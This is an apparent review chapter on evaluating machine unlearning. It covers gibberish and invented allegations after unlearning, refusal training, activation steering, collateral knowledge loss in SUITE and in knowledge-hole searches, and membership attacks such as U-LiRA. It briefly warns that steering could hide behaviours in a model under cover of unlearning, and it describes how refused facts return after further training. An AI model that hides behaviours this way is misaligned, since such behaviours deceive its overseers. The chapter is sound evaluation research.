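Peleg and colleagues asked a model which widely publicized incident of 2007 came to define Britney Spears's crisis before her conservatorship. The correct answer is that she shaved her head. After unlearning with NPO, the model's answer was a sex scandal, and after GradDiff it was a garbled reply that mentioned allegations of child abuse. Peleg and colleagues classify such replies as harmful hallucinations and consider them ethically and legally unacceptable.

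NPO had the lowest gibberish rate of the three suppression methods in the table, but a low rate does not rule out false answers, because a clearly written falsehood counts as readable. A retrained model may also invent answers. An invented book by an invented author does no harm, but an invented scandal about a living person can, which is a reason to prefer a refusal in such cases.

### Refusal as a training target

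Training a model towards a refusal gives it something to write, but the output can still be degenerate. JensUn used "No idea" as its target, and the model often produced "NoNoNo" instead. Among other changes in JensUn++, Peleg and colleagues took the wording of the refusal from the model's own replies to unanswerable questions, such as what Abraham Lincoln ate for breakfast on a certain day in 1863. For Llama, the resulting refusal was "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information", where the researchers had added "Unfortunately". They also put half of the training weight on the first token, because a wrong start affects everything after it.

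They also trained the model to stop partway through an answer. In half of the training cases, the refusal comes immediately. In the other half, it follows the opening tokens of the old answer, so the model learns to refuse even after it has begun to reveal the fact.

This last change shows that a refusal proves little about what a model knows. Without the change, Llama still gave no gibberish on the Challenger questions, and the training loss fell below one millionth. But the model revealed 48 percent of the facts under at least one phrasing, compared with none when the change was included.

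Even a model that reveals nothing may have kept the knowledge. After Peleg and colleagues used JensUn++ to remove all four topics from Ministral at once, none of their questions extracted a fact. They then trained the model further on the retain set alone, which contains none of the forgotten facts, and 23 percent of the forgotten facts became extractable. Some of these may be guesses, since SUITE has no retrained model to show how many facts a model could guess without having learned them. But guessing is unlikely to explain the results on Llama, where, after similar further training, 16 percent of the Challenger facts came back if the refusal began with "Unfortunately" and 48 percent if it did not. The wording of a refusal seems to affect how firmly it blocks access to facts still in the weights.

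Refusals cause two further problems. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained to say "I don't know" tended to say it in reply to common-sense questions too. Lu and colleagues point out that a fixed refusal makes it obvious whose data someone asked the developer to delete. If a model refuses to discuss one patient but guesses about people who were never in its training data, a user can tell that the patient's records once were.

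### Steering activations towards a concept

RMU produces incoherent text for a different reason. It pushes the activations for forget examples towards a random direction. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, replace this direction with one that represents a concept, such as truthfulness. To find the truthfulness direction, they collect true and false answers to questions, train a simple classifier to separate the model's activations for the two, and use the classifier's weights as the direction. During unlearning, they train the activations for forget examples towards their original values plus a multiple of this direction, and keep those for retain examples unchanged.

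A random direction is very unlikely to align closely with a given concept. Dang and colleagues derive a bound on this alignment. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the size used by Zephyr-7B, the chance that the cosine similarity is above 0.1 or below -0.1 is less than three in a billion.

They compared the two kinds of direction on the WMDP questions about biology and computer security. TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, measured truthfulness. The table gives accuracy in percent:

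| Model and direction | WMDP | MMLU | TruthfulQA, one correct option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 54.4 | 58.4 | 39.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, random | 25.6 | 55.9 | 38.4 |
| Zephyr-7B, truthfulness | 28.2 | 54.9 | 44.9 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 55.7 | 59.6 | 28.2 |
| Mistral-7B, random | 25.5 | 53.6 | 28.6 |
| Mistral-7B, truthfulness | 25.0 | 53.0 | 34.1 |

Steering towards truthfulness removed about as much measured hazardous knowledge as steering towards noise did, and slightly more general knowledge. It also made both models more truthful on TruthfulQA. But TruthfulQA's questions are on other subjects, so the results do not show whether a model answers a hazardous question in readable language or, if it does, whether the answer is true.

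The effect is also a risk because it reaches unrelated questions. When Dang and colleagues steered Zephyr-7B from negative towards positive sentiment, the share of negative film reviews that it labelled correctly fell from 82.5 to 43.9 percent. They warn that someone could misuse the technique to give a model hidden behaviours under cover of unlearning. Developers who use it therefore need to test the model's behaviour far outside the forget set.

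### Counting forgetting only when the reply is readable

Evaluators can also avoid rewarding gibberish by giving credit for forgetting only when a reply is readable. Peleg and colleagues report the gibberish rate and the share of facts they can extract, but do not combine the two. For the Challenger topic on Llama, they extracted no facts after unlearning with either GradDiff or JensUn++, so the two methods tie on forgetting. If only readable replies counted, GradDiff would get credit for at most 1.8 percent of its replies and JensUn++ for all of them.

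The rule would also change which setting looks best in Tang and Khanna's experiment. A rough version multiplies the unlearning score by the probability of clean text. SimNPO alone then gets 0.60. Including the added term raises this to 0.68 at a strength of 0.3 but lowers it to 0.46 at the default strength, which has the highest unlearning score before the multiplication.

A reply must be readable, but an evaluator also has to check its content. NPO's false answer about Spears would pass a readability check, as would a stock refusal from a model that retains the facts. When a reply makes a claim about a real person, the evaluator needs to check it for invented allegations. When the model refuses to answer, the evaluator needs to rephrase the question and to retrain the model on other facts, as Peleg and colleagues did, to see whether the answer returns.

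## Loss of related knowledge

A model trained to forget the Challenger disaster may refuse questions about it in readable text and also have forgotten the year of the shuttle's first flight. To find out, researchers have to ask about neighbouring facts, so they must first decide which facts are neighbours and which belong to the unlearning target.

### Why neighbouring facts disappear

Facts in a model share weights, so a change that removes one fact also affects others. Suppose that gradient ascent takes one small step of size η to raise the loss L on a forget example f. To a first approximation, the loss on another example n changes by

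η × ∇L(f) · ∇L(n)

Here ∇L is the gradient, which lists how strongly and in which direction each weight affects the loss. The dot product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. If f and n depend on the same weights in the same way, the product is positive and the loss on n rises too. If they depend on different weights, the product is close to zero and the loss on n hardly changes.

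In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this product predicts which records a model loses. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on news articles and on emails from the energy company Enron, then applied gradient ascent to a fifth of the personal details in the emails. Before unlearning, the model gave the correct detail for 14.5 percent of all the private records. Afterwards, it did so for 0.5 percent of the records in the forget set and 0.4 percent of those outside it. The more an outside record's gradient resembled the gradients of the forget set, the further its probability fell, with a correlation of 0.73. A person's position in the email network did not predict the loss (−0.05).

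Two questions can depend on the same weights because they share a subject, a word or merely a form. Peleg and colleagues test these three kinds of overlap separately in SUITE:

| Overlap with the Challenger disaster | Example of a fact the model should keep |
|---|---|
| Semantic: the same or a similar subject | the year in which the shuttle Challenger first flew |
| Lexical: the same word, another subject | the depth of Challenger Deep, the deepest known point in the ocean |
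| Syntactic: the same form of question, another subject | how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres |

Lexical damage can be crude. One test question was which letter is the first to appear a second time in the word "Challenger". Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct originally answered correctly with L. The researchers then made it unlearn the Challenger disaster, using training data in which the word occurred only in the forget set. After unlearning with GradDiff, the model answered S, and after unlearning with RMU, it repeated the word "Answer". The RMU model broke down at every capitalized "Challenger" but handled the lowercase "challenger" normally, so it had apparently learned to react to a specific string of characters.

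### How SUITE measures the loss

The four topics in SUITE, which Peleg and colleagues published in July 2026, pose different problems for unlearning. The Challenger disaster is hard to separate from the rest of the shuttle programme, while the Salem witch trials are a fairly isolated episode. For Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship, unlearning has to remove sensitive details about a person and keep the rest of the model's knowledge about them.

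Each topic consists of 25 facts, and SUITE tests each fact with three kinds of question. A direct question names the topic and asks for the fact, for example how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart. A reverse question gives the fact and asks which shuttle it concerns. An indirect question omits the name and requires an extra step of reasoning, for example by asking about the disaster of January 1986. The training data contain direct and reverse questions, but indirect ones appear only in the evaluation. Each question has 15 variants, so there are 45 attempts per fact, and a fact counts as forgotten only if all 45 fail. One AI model wrote the training variants and another wrote the evaluation variants, so that a method cannot succeed by adapting to one style of wording.

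SUITE groups the knowledge that the model should keep into 16 tiers, numbered from 0 (closest to the removed knowledge) to 15 (furthest from it). In the Challenger topic, tier 0 covers the shuttle itself apart from the disaster. Later tiers cover the shuttle Columbia and its disaster, then other accidents and space missions. The last five tiers never appear in training, so they test whether the model also keeps knowledge that the training did not cover. SUITE adds the lexical and syntactic questions from the table and some general knowledge questions, such as the year Julius Caesar was assassinated.

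The retention score is the average share of all these questions that the model answers correctly. A small model knows only some of the answers to begin with, so its score after unlearning needs to be compared with its score before. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 51.1 percent before unlearning.

### How an older test misled

Earlier benchmarks had much narrower questions. To find out what they missed, Peleg and colleagues rebuilt the design of one of them, LKF, which covers lesser-known historical facts, from SUITE's own material. This version asks only direct questions about the target. It checks retention with questions about neighbouring subjects that the model has already seen in training. They unlearned the Challenger disaster from Llama using this narrower data and then gave the resulting models both tests. All figures are percentages:

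| Method | Forget facts extracted, older test | Retain questions seen in training, older test | Forget facts extracted, SUITE | All retain questions, SUITE | Tier 0, the shuttle itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.0 | 27.7 | 100.0 | 51.1 | 44.0 |
| GradDiff | 0.0 | 44.9 | 16.0 | 23.8 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 16.0 | 76.5 | 96.0 | 40.8 | 16.0 |
| RMU | 4.0 | 26.1 | 100.0 | 46.9 | 0.0 |
| JensUn++ | 0.0 | 24.1 | 4.0 | 47.1 | 0.0 |

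On the older test, GradDiff removed every fact about the disaster and raised accuracy on the retain questions from 27.7 to 44.9 percent, because the model had memorized the answers it was trained on. On new questions from the same tiers, its accuracy fell from 36.0 to 13.6 percent. Across all of SUITE's retain questions, the model lost more than half of what it originally knew. Accuracy also fell from 36 to 6 percent on syntactic questions such as those about Usain Bolt, and from 86 to 64 percent on general knowledge.

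RMU failed in both directions. The older test extracted only 4 percent of the facts, but SUITE's reverse questions extracted all of them. The model also could no longer answer any tier 0 questions about the shuttle. The model's reaction to the capitalized word "Challenger" would explain both results. Direct questions and questions about the shuttle's history contain the name, and the model responds with nonsense. A reverse question asks for the shuttle that broke apart after 73 seconds without naming it, so the model answers normally.

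The table also suggests that how a method protects the retain set affects how much knowledge the model keeps. GradDiff and NPO train the model on the correct answers to retain questions, which rewards memorizing those answers. RMU and JensUn++ train it to stay close to the original model's activations or output on the same questions. RMU and JensUn++ scored lower than GradDiff and NPO on the questions used in training but kept more knowledge overall.

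### How far the damage reaches

The narrow training data exaggerate the damage that careful unlearning would cause. For their main experiment on all four topics, Peleg and colleagues therefore trained with SUITE's own data, which include many neighbouring facts. The results for Ministral-3-3B, again in percent, were:

| Method | Tier 0 | Tiers 1–10 | Tiers 11–15, absent from training | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
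| Original model | 38.7 | 40.5 | 58.8 | 65.3 |
| GradDiff | 12.0 | 26.2 | 38.6 | 65.6 |
| NPO | 25.3 | 25.8 | 44.2 | 66.0 |
| JensUn++ | 29.3 | 37.0 | 53.0 | 64.5 |

GradDiff removed about two thirds of the closest knowledge and about a third of the most distant, while the MMLU score rose slightly. Even JensUn++, which did the least damage, removed about a quarter of what the model knew in tier 0.

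Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, found the same decline with distance in Wikipedia text. They sorted passages into ten topics and drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. After unlearning each set separately, they measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. With gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, perplexity rose on average 5.2-fold on the forget set, 3.8-fold on other passages about the same topic and 2.4-fold on the other nine topics. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about these three groups of passages fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 percentage points. Gradient ascent is an extreme case because it ran without retain training. The other two methods, one of which was NPO, raised perplexity on the forget set by at most 65 percent.

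Su and colleagues also tried to predict the damage before unlearning, using only the texts. They represented each passage as an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and compared the forget set with each set of passages on which the model might get worse. The distance between the average embeddings of the two sets was the strongest predictor. On a topic not used to fit them, the best of three regression models explained between 58 and 89 percent of the variation in damage, depending on the language model and the unlearning method. But the choice of regression model made a large difference. For gradient ascent on Qwen2.5-7B, one explained 75 percent and another only 26 percent. These predictions are probably accurate enough for deciding where to add retain data, but they cannot replace a test after unlearning.

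This is compatible with the result on the Enron emails. Colleagues who often write to each other need not have similar contact details. Passages with similar embeddings, however, usually share words and subject matter, so they probably rely on many of the same weights.

### Searching for knowledge holes

SUITE's questions are the same for every model, so they can miss damage that is peculiar to one. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, instead search each unlearned model for questions that it can no longer answer. They call a question a knowledge hole if it meets four conditions:

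1. The question is valid and well formed.
2. The original model answers it well.
3. The unlearned model answers it badly.
4. The forget set does not contain the information needed to answer it.

Their search has two parts. To find adjacent holes, they take keywords from the forget set and have a language model write harmless questions about them. If a harmful text explains how to mix two substances to make a bomb, a question might concern mixing ingredients in cooking. To find more distant holes, which they call latent, they use reinforcement learning to train a second language model to write questions that the unlearned model fails. An AI judge gives the highest reward to valid questions that elicit gibberish and no reward to invalid ones. Additional rewards for variety keep the second model from repeating one successful approach. Finally, another AI model discards invalid questions and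 those answerable from the forget set.

They applied RMU to Zephyr-7B with biology texts from WMDP. They applied three other methods to Mistral-7B with 50 examples of harmful advice on subjects such as drugs and weapons. One combined gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's output on the retain set. The second, LLMU, combined gradient ascent and retain training with random answers to harmful questions, and the third was NPO with retain training. A judge scored the replies from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant gibberish or an unfinished answer:

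| Method | Average score on adjacent questions | Adjacent questions with a score of 1 | Latent questions with a score of 1 | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.8 → 4.5 | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5% → 57.4% |
| Gradient ascent with output penalty | 7.3 → 2.3 | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5% → 51.6% |
| LLMU | 7.3 → 3.5 | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5% → 51.2% |
| NPO with retain training | 7.3 → 3.7 | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5% → 53.6% |

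The 98.7 percent figure is the most striking but the least informative, because the search kept only questions that had already produced the worst possible result, and nearly all of them were bound to fail again. It shows that such holes exist, but not that an ordinary user would often encounter one. The original Mistral model also averaged only about 6 out of 10 on the latent questions, so the requirement that it answer them well was fairly loose.

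The adjacent questions give stronger evidence because nobody selected them for producing failures. The original models never got the lowest score on them, whereas the unlearned models got it on between a third and three quarters of them. RMU's model could not coherently answer, for example, how virology relates to molecular biology, medicine and biochemistry.

MMLU missed almost all of this damage, partly because it covers few of the affected subjects and partly because it is multiple-choice. MT-Bench, in which a judge grades open-ended answers, picked up some of it. The score fell from 6.7 to 5.1 after LLMU and to 5.5 after gradient ascent with the output penalty, but only from 7.3 to 7.0 after RMU.

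Unlearning can also create knowledge holes by damaging a model's ability to answer in a particular style. In *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models*, You, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed unsafe answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that accepts both images and text, then gave it harmless tasks that called for the same style of answer, such as step-by-step instructions. After unlearning with RMU, the quality of its answers fell by more than 79 percent, while its scores on standard image-understanding tests fell only modestly.

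In other cases, a harmless question fails only because of the text around it. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, placed a hazardous WMDP question before each MMLU question and scored only the MMLU answer. Zephyr-7B got 55.9 percent of these MMLU questions right before unlearning and 29.5 percent after RMU, not far above chance, although it still scored 56.5 percent on MMLU alone. Their own method, RA², differs from RMU mainly in that it pulls the activations for forget text towards the nearest activations that the model produces for ordinary text, rather than pushing them in a random direction. With RA², accuracy after a hazardous question stayed at 42.2 percent, and the removal of hazardous knowledge was only slightly weaker. Reversing the pull into a push lowered this accuracy to 24.0 percent but hardly changed the plain MMLU score, so the harm to nearby questions depended on the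 direction in which the method moved the activations.

### OU@ε: measuring damage without the retained data

All of these tests need questions about what the model should keep. Ha, Park and Yoon (2026), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, propose a measure for image classifiers, called OU@ε, that needs only the forget set. They study the removal of whole classes, for example all cats from a classifier for ten kinds of animals and vehicles. In their view the damage is greatest near the border of the removed class, among dogs that look rather like cats. An evaluator without any photographs of dogs can approximate this border region by altering photographs of cats:

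1. Change a cat photograph very slightly, in the direction that most increases the original model's error, so that it moves towards another class. The limit ε, here 0.03, is the most that any pixel value may change.
2. Run the original model on the altered photograph, delete the probability it gives to "cat", and rescale the other probabilities so that they add up to 1.
3. Run the unlearned model on the same photograph and measure how far its probabilities differ from the rescaled ones.
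4. Average this difference over all the altered photographs.

Ha and colleagues measure the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and, with natural logarithms, at most 0.69. Suppose the original model gives an altered photograph a probability of 0.5 for cat, 0.4 for dog and 0.1 for deer. Removing cat and rescaling the rest to sum to 1 gives 0.8 for dog and 0.2 for deer. An unlearned model that gives these values scores 0. One that reverses them scores about 0.19, because it has lost the information that the animal looks more like a dog than a deer.

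To check the measure against real images, they also tested each model on the 2 percent of retained test photographs that most resembled the forgotten class. The results for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, include:

| Model | Accuracy on all retained classes | Accuracy on the nearest 2% | OU@ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.8% | – |
| Retrained | 94.7% | 81.1% | 0.238 |
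| Gradient ascent | 81.4% | 37.8% | 0.327 |
| Boundary Shrink | 87.2% | 54.4% | 0.144 |
| DELETE | 94.0% | 74.4% | 0.122 |
| Spotter | 94.0% | 77.2% | 0.023 |

Boundary Shrink relabels each forget image with the most similar other class. DELETE trains the model to match its original probabilities with the forgotten class removed. Ha and colleagues' method, Spotter, does the same but also uses altered photographs.

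The averages hide damage to the retained photographs nearest the forgotten class. DELETE is within a percentage point of the retrained model across all retained classes but almost seven points behind on these photographs. The original model does poorly on them because it confuses them with the class to be removed, a mistake a model can no longer make once that class is gone.

However, OU@ε has a serious weakness as a measure of over-removal. The retrained model has the second-worst score in the table, although it is the most accurate on the nearest photographs. This happens because OU@ε compares models with the original, and a classifier trained without cats will classify cat-like images differently from the original. Ha and colleagues accept this because they want to preserve the original model's knowledge and do not treat the retrained model as their standard. A developer who does treat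 it as the standard should not aim for a score of zero.

Spotter's low score should also be discounted somewhat, because its training minimizes nearly the same quantity that OU@ε measures. Its 77.2 percent on real photographs is better evidence that it protects neighbours. A low score also does not mean that removal worked. On CIFAR-100, a method called Boundary Expand scored only 0.004, yet an attacker with five images of each forgotten class could restore the model's accuracy on those classes to 100 percent.

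### Where the target ends

Every score for collateral forgetting depends on a decision about what belongs to the target. After training on the older, narrower data, JensUn++ left Llama unable to answer any tier 0 question about the shuttle. This is a complete loss of the closest neighbouring knowledge if the developer wanted the model to forget the disaster, but a complete success if the developer wanted it to forget the shuttle. The training data did not specify which was intended, because no retain example mentioned the shuttle. As Peleg and colleagues put it, the retain set "defines the effective forget set".

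One objection to scores of this kind is that they count some thorough removal as damage, since some neighbouring facts reveal the target and should be removed too. For example, a model may no longer produce the figure of 73 seconds but still give the times at which Challenger lifted off (11:38:00) and broke apart (11:39:13). Anyone who asks for both times can subtract one from the other to get the figure.

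Whether the objection holds depends on the developer's aim. If the aim is to delete particular documents, the standard is a model retrained without them. That model would still learn both times if they appeared in a remaining document, so the unlearned model should retain them too. The objection has more force when the aim is to remove a topic or a dangerous capability, because the developer then wants to keep people from obtaining the facts by any route.

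Even then, the objection applies only to the loss of facts that help someone work out the target. The year of the shuttle's first flight does not help anyone infer how the accident happened, and neither does the depth of Challenger Deep or Usain Bolt's time. The objection also does not apply to GradDiff's loss of general knowledge. Most of the loss in these experiments therefore counts as damage on any reasonable reading of the target.

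The objection is harder to answer for knowledge close to the target, because there is no clear point at which related knowledge stops helping someone infer what was removed. A general account of virology might help someone understand a hazardous method, but so might a school textbook. Removing everything that could help would remove most of biology. A developer who accepts the objection has to decide how much help is too much, which is a judgement about risk and can't be determined from a retention score.

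Researchers draw the line in different ways. Ko and colleagues exclude a question if the forget set contains its answer. For RMU, their filters left only 105 of 1,000 adjacent questions, probably because the forget texts were biomedical papers full of harmless information. Their rule therefore treats harmless facts in those papers as part of the target, but it keeps questions whose answers could help someone infer a hazardous fact. Ling and colleagues count an answer as benign only if it neither conveys the target knowledge nor helps someone infer or retrieve it. Peleg and colleagues list the facts to remove and check by hand that the retain questions lie outside them. Because of these differences, a model's retention score on one test does little to predict how it would do on another.

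SUITE's indirect questions partly address leakage by inference. They test whether the model itself can reach the target in several steps, but not whether a user could collect harmless answers and do the last step alone, as with the two times. To test for that, an evaluator would have to record the model's answers about neighbouring facts and see whether someone could reconstruct the target from them. Reporting retention tier by tier, as Peleg and colleagues do, at least lets readers who prefer a wider target leave out the nearest tiers and recalculate the loss.

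### Whether selective forgetting is possible

Chen and colleagues draw a much more pessimistic conclusion from the spread of forgetting among the Enron records, calling it "fundamentally impossible" to forget specific data while keeping related information. Their experiment does not support so strong a claim, because they never tried to make the model keep related information. The records that disappeared along with the forget set were other people's private details, which the researchers also wanted to remove. The retain set consisted of news articles, and the model kept that knowledge fairly well. Its score on questions about the articles fell only from 27.4 to 26.7, and its MMLU score did not change.

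Another possible explanation is that the model learned not to answer questions of a particular form, a syntactic effect like the one SUITE tests with Usain Bolt. All the questions followed one template, which asked for a certain type of detail about a named person. The details were still in the weights, since after further training on 50 examples the model gave about 54 percent of them correctly, both inside and outside the forget set, compared with 13 percent for a retrained model after similar training.

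SUITE provides a fairer test, because its training data contain neighbours that the model should keep. Peleg and colleagues ran each method on the Challenger disaster twice, once with the older, narrower data and once with SUITE's, and evaluated both versions with SUITE. The original model revealed all the facts and scored 51.1 percent for retention. The results in percent were:

| Method | Forget facts extracted, older data | Forget facts extracted, SUITE data | Retention, older data | Retention, SUITE data |
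|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 16.0 | 4.0 | 23.8 | 45.2 |
| PDU | 92.0 | 36.0 | 39.5 | 46.8 |
| NPO | 96.0 | 12.0 | 40.8 | 39.8 |
| RMU | 100.0 | 100.0 | 46.9 | 49.8 |
| JensUn++ | 4.0 | 0.0 | 47.1 | 50.5 |

With better data, GradDiff kept almost twice as much knowledge and also removed more of the target. The product of gradients suggests why. An unlearning step on the disaster raises the loss on the shuttle's first flight through the weights they share, and a retain step on the first flight lowers it again. Over many steps, these effects on the shared weights roughly cancel, and the changes that remain mostly concern the disaster alone. If the retain set contains no closely related facts like the first flight, the retain steps don't counteract the damage to them.

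The improvement was not universal. With the new data, models trained with NPO forgot far more but retained slightly less, and models trained with RMU still revealed every fact under at least one phrasing. The results also do not demonstrate selective erasure, because JensUn++ teaches the model to refuse, and some of the facts return when the model is trained further on harmless questions. The experiment shows only that a method can block access to one topic with little effect on neighbouring topics. This refutes the claim that such selectivity is impossible in a model's answers, but the experiment does not settle whether it is possible for the knowledge stored in the weights.

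The repairs Ko and colleagues attempted give more reason for doubt. They first trained the model unlearned with LLMU on the holes they had found. This restored the lost answers, but it also brought back harmful answers to 10 percent of the harmful prompts with ordinary training, and to 90 percent with training that matched the original model's output. A new search found more holes in both versions.

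They then added the holes to the retain set and repeated the unlearning from the original model. After the first round, the share of adjacent questions with the lowest score fell from 38.5 to 8.1 percent. It rose to 65.2 percent after the second round and was 27.6 percent after the third. In every round, a new search found latent questions, and at least 87 percent of them got the lowest score. The design may be part of the problem, because the retain set stayed at 817 examples and adding questions to protect one area displaced questions that protected another.

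The two groups also looked for damage differently. Peleg and colleagues tested retention with new questions, but most came from the same tiers as the training data, and they used adversarial questions only to extract the target. Ko and colleagues used an adaptive search to find whatever each model had lost. A model that does well on SUITE could therefore still have lost knowledge that no tier covers. Running the same search on a model trained with SUITE's data would show how far its better retention extends beyond those tiers.

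## Forgotten examples that look too unfamiliar

A model can write fluently, keep its related knowledge and still reveal which examples a developer removed. This happens when unlearning pushes the loss on those examples above the loss on comparable examples that the model never saw.

### The Streisand effect

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, called this problem the Streisand effect, after Barbra Streisand, whose 2003 lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. One method they tested on image classifiers was to train the classifier on the forgotten images with random labels, which seems a natural way to make it guess.

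They then measured the entropy of the classifier's output, which is zero when the classifier gives all the probability to one class and highest when it gives every class the same probability. The original model was very confident about the images it had trained on, and a retrained model was less confident about the forgotten ones. After training with random labels, the entropy of the forgotten images clustered around the level of pure chance. A retrained model is seldom that uncertain, so images with such high entropy stand out. When Golatkar and colleagues deleted only 100 images of a class, retrained models misclassified just 15.3 percent of the deleted celebrity faces and 19.3 percent of the deleted CIFAR-10 images.

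### High loss as a sign of membership

The same thing can happen with loss. Suppose the losses on texts the model never saw are normally distributed with a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the losses on forgotten texts have the same spread. An attacker gets one text of each kind and has to say which is which. The difference between the two losses has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.71.

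If the forgotten texts have a mean loss of 2.0, a forgotten text has a lower loss than an unseen one with probability about 0.92. If unlearning raises their mean to 3.0, the attacker can only guess. If it continues until the mean is 5.0, the forgotten text has the higher loss with probability about 0.998, so the forgotten texts are easier to identify than they were at 2.0.

An attacker who looks only for low loss will miss this. The table compares two rules that wrongly flag the same share of unseen texts:

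| Rule | Unseen texts flagged | Forgotten texts flagged, mean 2.0 | Forgotten texts flagged, mean 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss below 2.16 | 4.6% | 63% | 0% |
| Loss below 2.0 or above 4.0 | 4.6% | 50% | 98% |

An attacker that checks both tails is somewhat worse at detecting under-removal but catches almost all of the over-removed texts. Many evaluations still check only one tail. *UNO* (2025), a study of unlearning in generative models, treats lower loss as the sign of membership, although it notes a case that violates this assumption.

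An attacker can also identify forgotten texts whose average loss equals that of unseen texts. If the forgotten texts had a mean loss of 3.0 but a standard deviation of only 0.1, 95 percent of them would lie between 2.8 and 3.2, compared with 31 percent of the unseen texts. The AUC would be 0.5, yet an attacker who flagged every text in that range would be right 82 percent of the time. In their unlearning competition, Triantafillou and colleagues found that some methods produced narrow distributions like this, so they tried rules with one threshold and with two, and scored each forgotten example by whichever rule worked best.

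An attacker may be able to identify forgotten examples from the text of a model's answers, without seeing the loss. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) tests this by comparing answers to questions about TOFU's forgotten authors with answers to questions of the same style and length about other names. After GradDiff, an anomaly score distinguished the forget questions with an AUC above 0.97. After WGA, a variant of gradient ascent, the AUC was between 0.79 and 0.98, depending on model size. The forget questions were also detectable after training a model to prefer answers like "I don't know", with an AUC that rose from 0.61 for a model of one billion parameters to 0.88 for one of eight billion.

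### U-LiRA: a separate test for each example

All the loss rules above apply the same thresholds to every text, although some texts are much easier to predict than others. A model might have a loss of 1.5 on a routine weather report and 4.5 on a dense legal contract if it has never seen either. If a model trained on both has a loss of 3.0 on each after unlearning, neither loss is unusual for text in general, but unlearning has removed too much of the weather report and too little of the contract.

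Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, adapted an existing membership attack, LiRA, to judge each example against its own history. Their version, U-LiRA, works as follows:

1. The attacker trains many shadow models, which imitate the target model's training on different random samples of the data.
2. For a given example, the attacker takes shadow models that trained on it and applies the unlearning method to them. A second group consists of shadow models that never trained on it.
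3. The attacker records the probability p that each model gives to the correct answer, rescaled as log(p / (1 − p)) so that the values come closer to a normal distribution.
4. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the values from the unlearned models and another to those from the models that never saw the example.
5. The attacker records the same value for the target model and divides its density under the first distribution by its density under the second. If this likelihood ratio is above 1, the attacker concludes that the example was in the training data.

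For the weather report, suppose that the unlearned shadow models have a mean loss of 3.0 and the others a mean of 1.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the target model's loss is 2.8, the ratio is about 27 to 1 in favour of unlearning. The attacker does not have to decide in advance whether high or low loss is suspicious, because the shadow models show which side the unlearned values fall on.

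Hayes and colleagues first tested U-LiRA on CIFAR-10. They trained 256 classifiers, each on a random half of the training images, and unlearned 40 sets of 200 images from each. This produced 10,240 unlearned models for each method, and they used half as shadow models and half as targets. For comparison, they also ran an average-case attack, which trains a single classifier on the losses of many forgotten and unseen images.

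Before unlearning, the average-case attack and U-LiRA were both right more than 78 percent of the time. After the two most successful unlearning methods, the average-case attack's accuracy fell below 55 percent, but U-LiRA's lead over random guessing was two to three times as large as the average-case attack's. The average-case attack did worse even though it could train on labelled outputs from the target model. Both attacks ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order, so the average-case attack, which takes less compute, may be enough to choose between methods, but it overstates how well the best one protects people.

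The clearest evidence of overshooting comes from their test on the language model PaLM 2. They trained it further on 1,000 ordinary prompts and answers and on three groups of 100 examples: random strings, invented private details such as a person's salary, and false answers to simple questions. After the model had memorized all 300 examples, they unlearned one group at a time and ran the attack after each of ten passes.

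After the second pass, the values for the random strings from the unlearned models overlapped with those from models that had never seen the strings, and the attack became much less accurate. From the third pass on, the two distributions separated again, but in the opposite order, and by the tenth pass the attack was as successful as before unlearning. Hayes and colleagues attribute this to over-unlearning, which can make an example identifiable "through extremely large losses". For the private details, the two distributions converged only slowly. The attack was still right almost 80 percent of the time after ten passes, so no single stopping point would have suited both groups.

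The comparison models had seen none of the three groups, whereas each unlearned model had kept the two it was not meant to forget. A proper retrained model would have kept those two as well. This flaw affects the exact numbers, but it cannot explain why the random strings moved past the comparison models, since those models stayed the same from one pass to the next.

An obvious remedy is to stop unlearning each example at its own point. Hayes and colleagues tried this with gradient ascent on the random strings. They stopped training on a string once its probability fell below its average in models that had never seen it. The probabilities of many dropped strings kept falling, probably because the model was learning to give any random string a high loss. When more than half the strings had been dropped, the attack was still right over 75 percent of the time.

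U-LiRA can also underestimate leakage, because it assumes normal distributions. For one CIFAR-10 image whose values were skewed, U-LiRA was right only 50.1 percent of the time, while an attack that estimated the shape of the distributions from the data was right 55.6 percent of the time. In an artificial case with two peaks, U-LiRA was right about 58 percent of the time and the other attack about 80 percent.

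### RULI: leakage and faithful removal are different questions

Unlearning also changes a model's response to examples that were never in its training data. U-LiRA ignores this change, because it compares unlearned models with models that have not gone through any unlearning. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, therefore divide the evaluation into two tests, together called RULI:

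- The privacy test asks whether an attacker who has only the unlearned model can tell a forgotten example from one that was never in the training data. Its comparison distribution comes from models that never trained on the example but have unlearned other examples.
- The efficacy test asks whether the unlearned model treats a forgotten example as a model trained without it would. Its comparison distribution comes from models that never trained on the example and have not unlearned anything.

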